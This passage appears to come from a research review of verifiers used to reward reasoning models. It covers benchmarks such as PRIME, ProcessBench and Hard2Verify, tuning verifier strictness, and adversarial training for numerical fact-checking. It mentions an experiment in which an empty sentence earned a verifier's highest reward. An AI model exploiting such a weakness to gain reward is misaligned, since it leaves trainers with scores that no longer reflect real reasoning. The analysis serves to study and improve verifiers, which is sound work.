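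*PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for mathematics and engineering, tests the reasoning directly by including solutions with a correct answer but a flawed derivation. Verifiers that did better on the benchmark also gave higher and steadier rewards when used for training. Steadier rewards are useful, but higher rewards are weak evidence of better reasoning, because the empty sentence in the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues earned the highest possible reward.

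*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) adjusts the internal states of a verifier that writes critiques to control how strict it is. The tests use ProcessBench and a similar benchmark, Hard2Verify, so they measure the soundness of steps rather than final accuracy.

None of these methods has a comparable test on numerical fact-checking. The closest attempts are Smink's scoping-aware scores and the rewards for human-like critiques that Wang and colleagues used on other tasks. Adversarial training would be a natural next step for a verifier that receives the passages, because a program can easily create scoping errors with known labels, as in the edits to Newark trace A. The verifier might learn only to recognise the program's edits, so the test set would need errors made by real generators and labelled by people.
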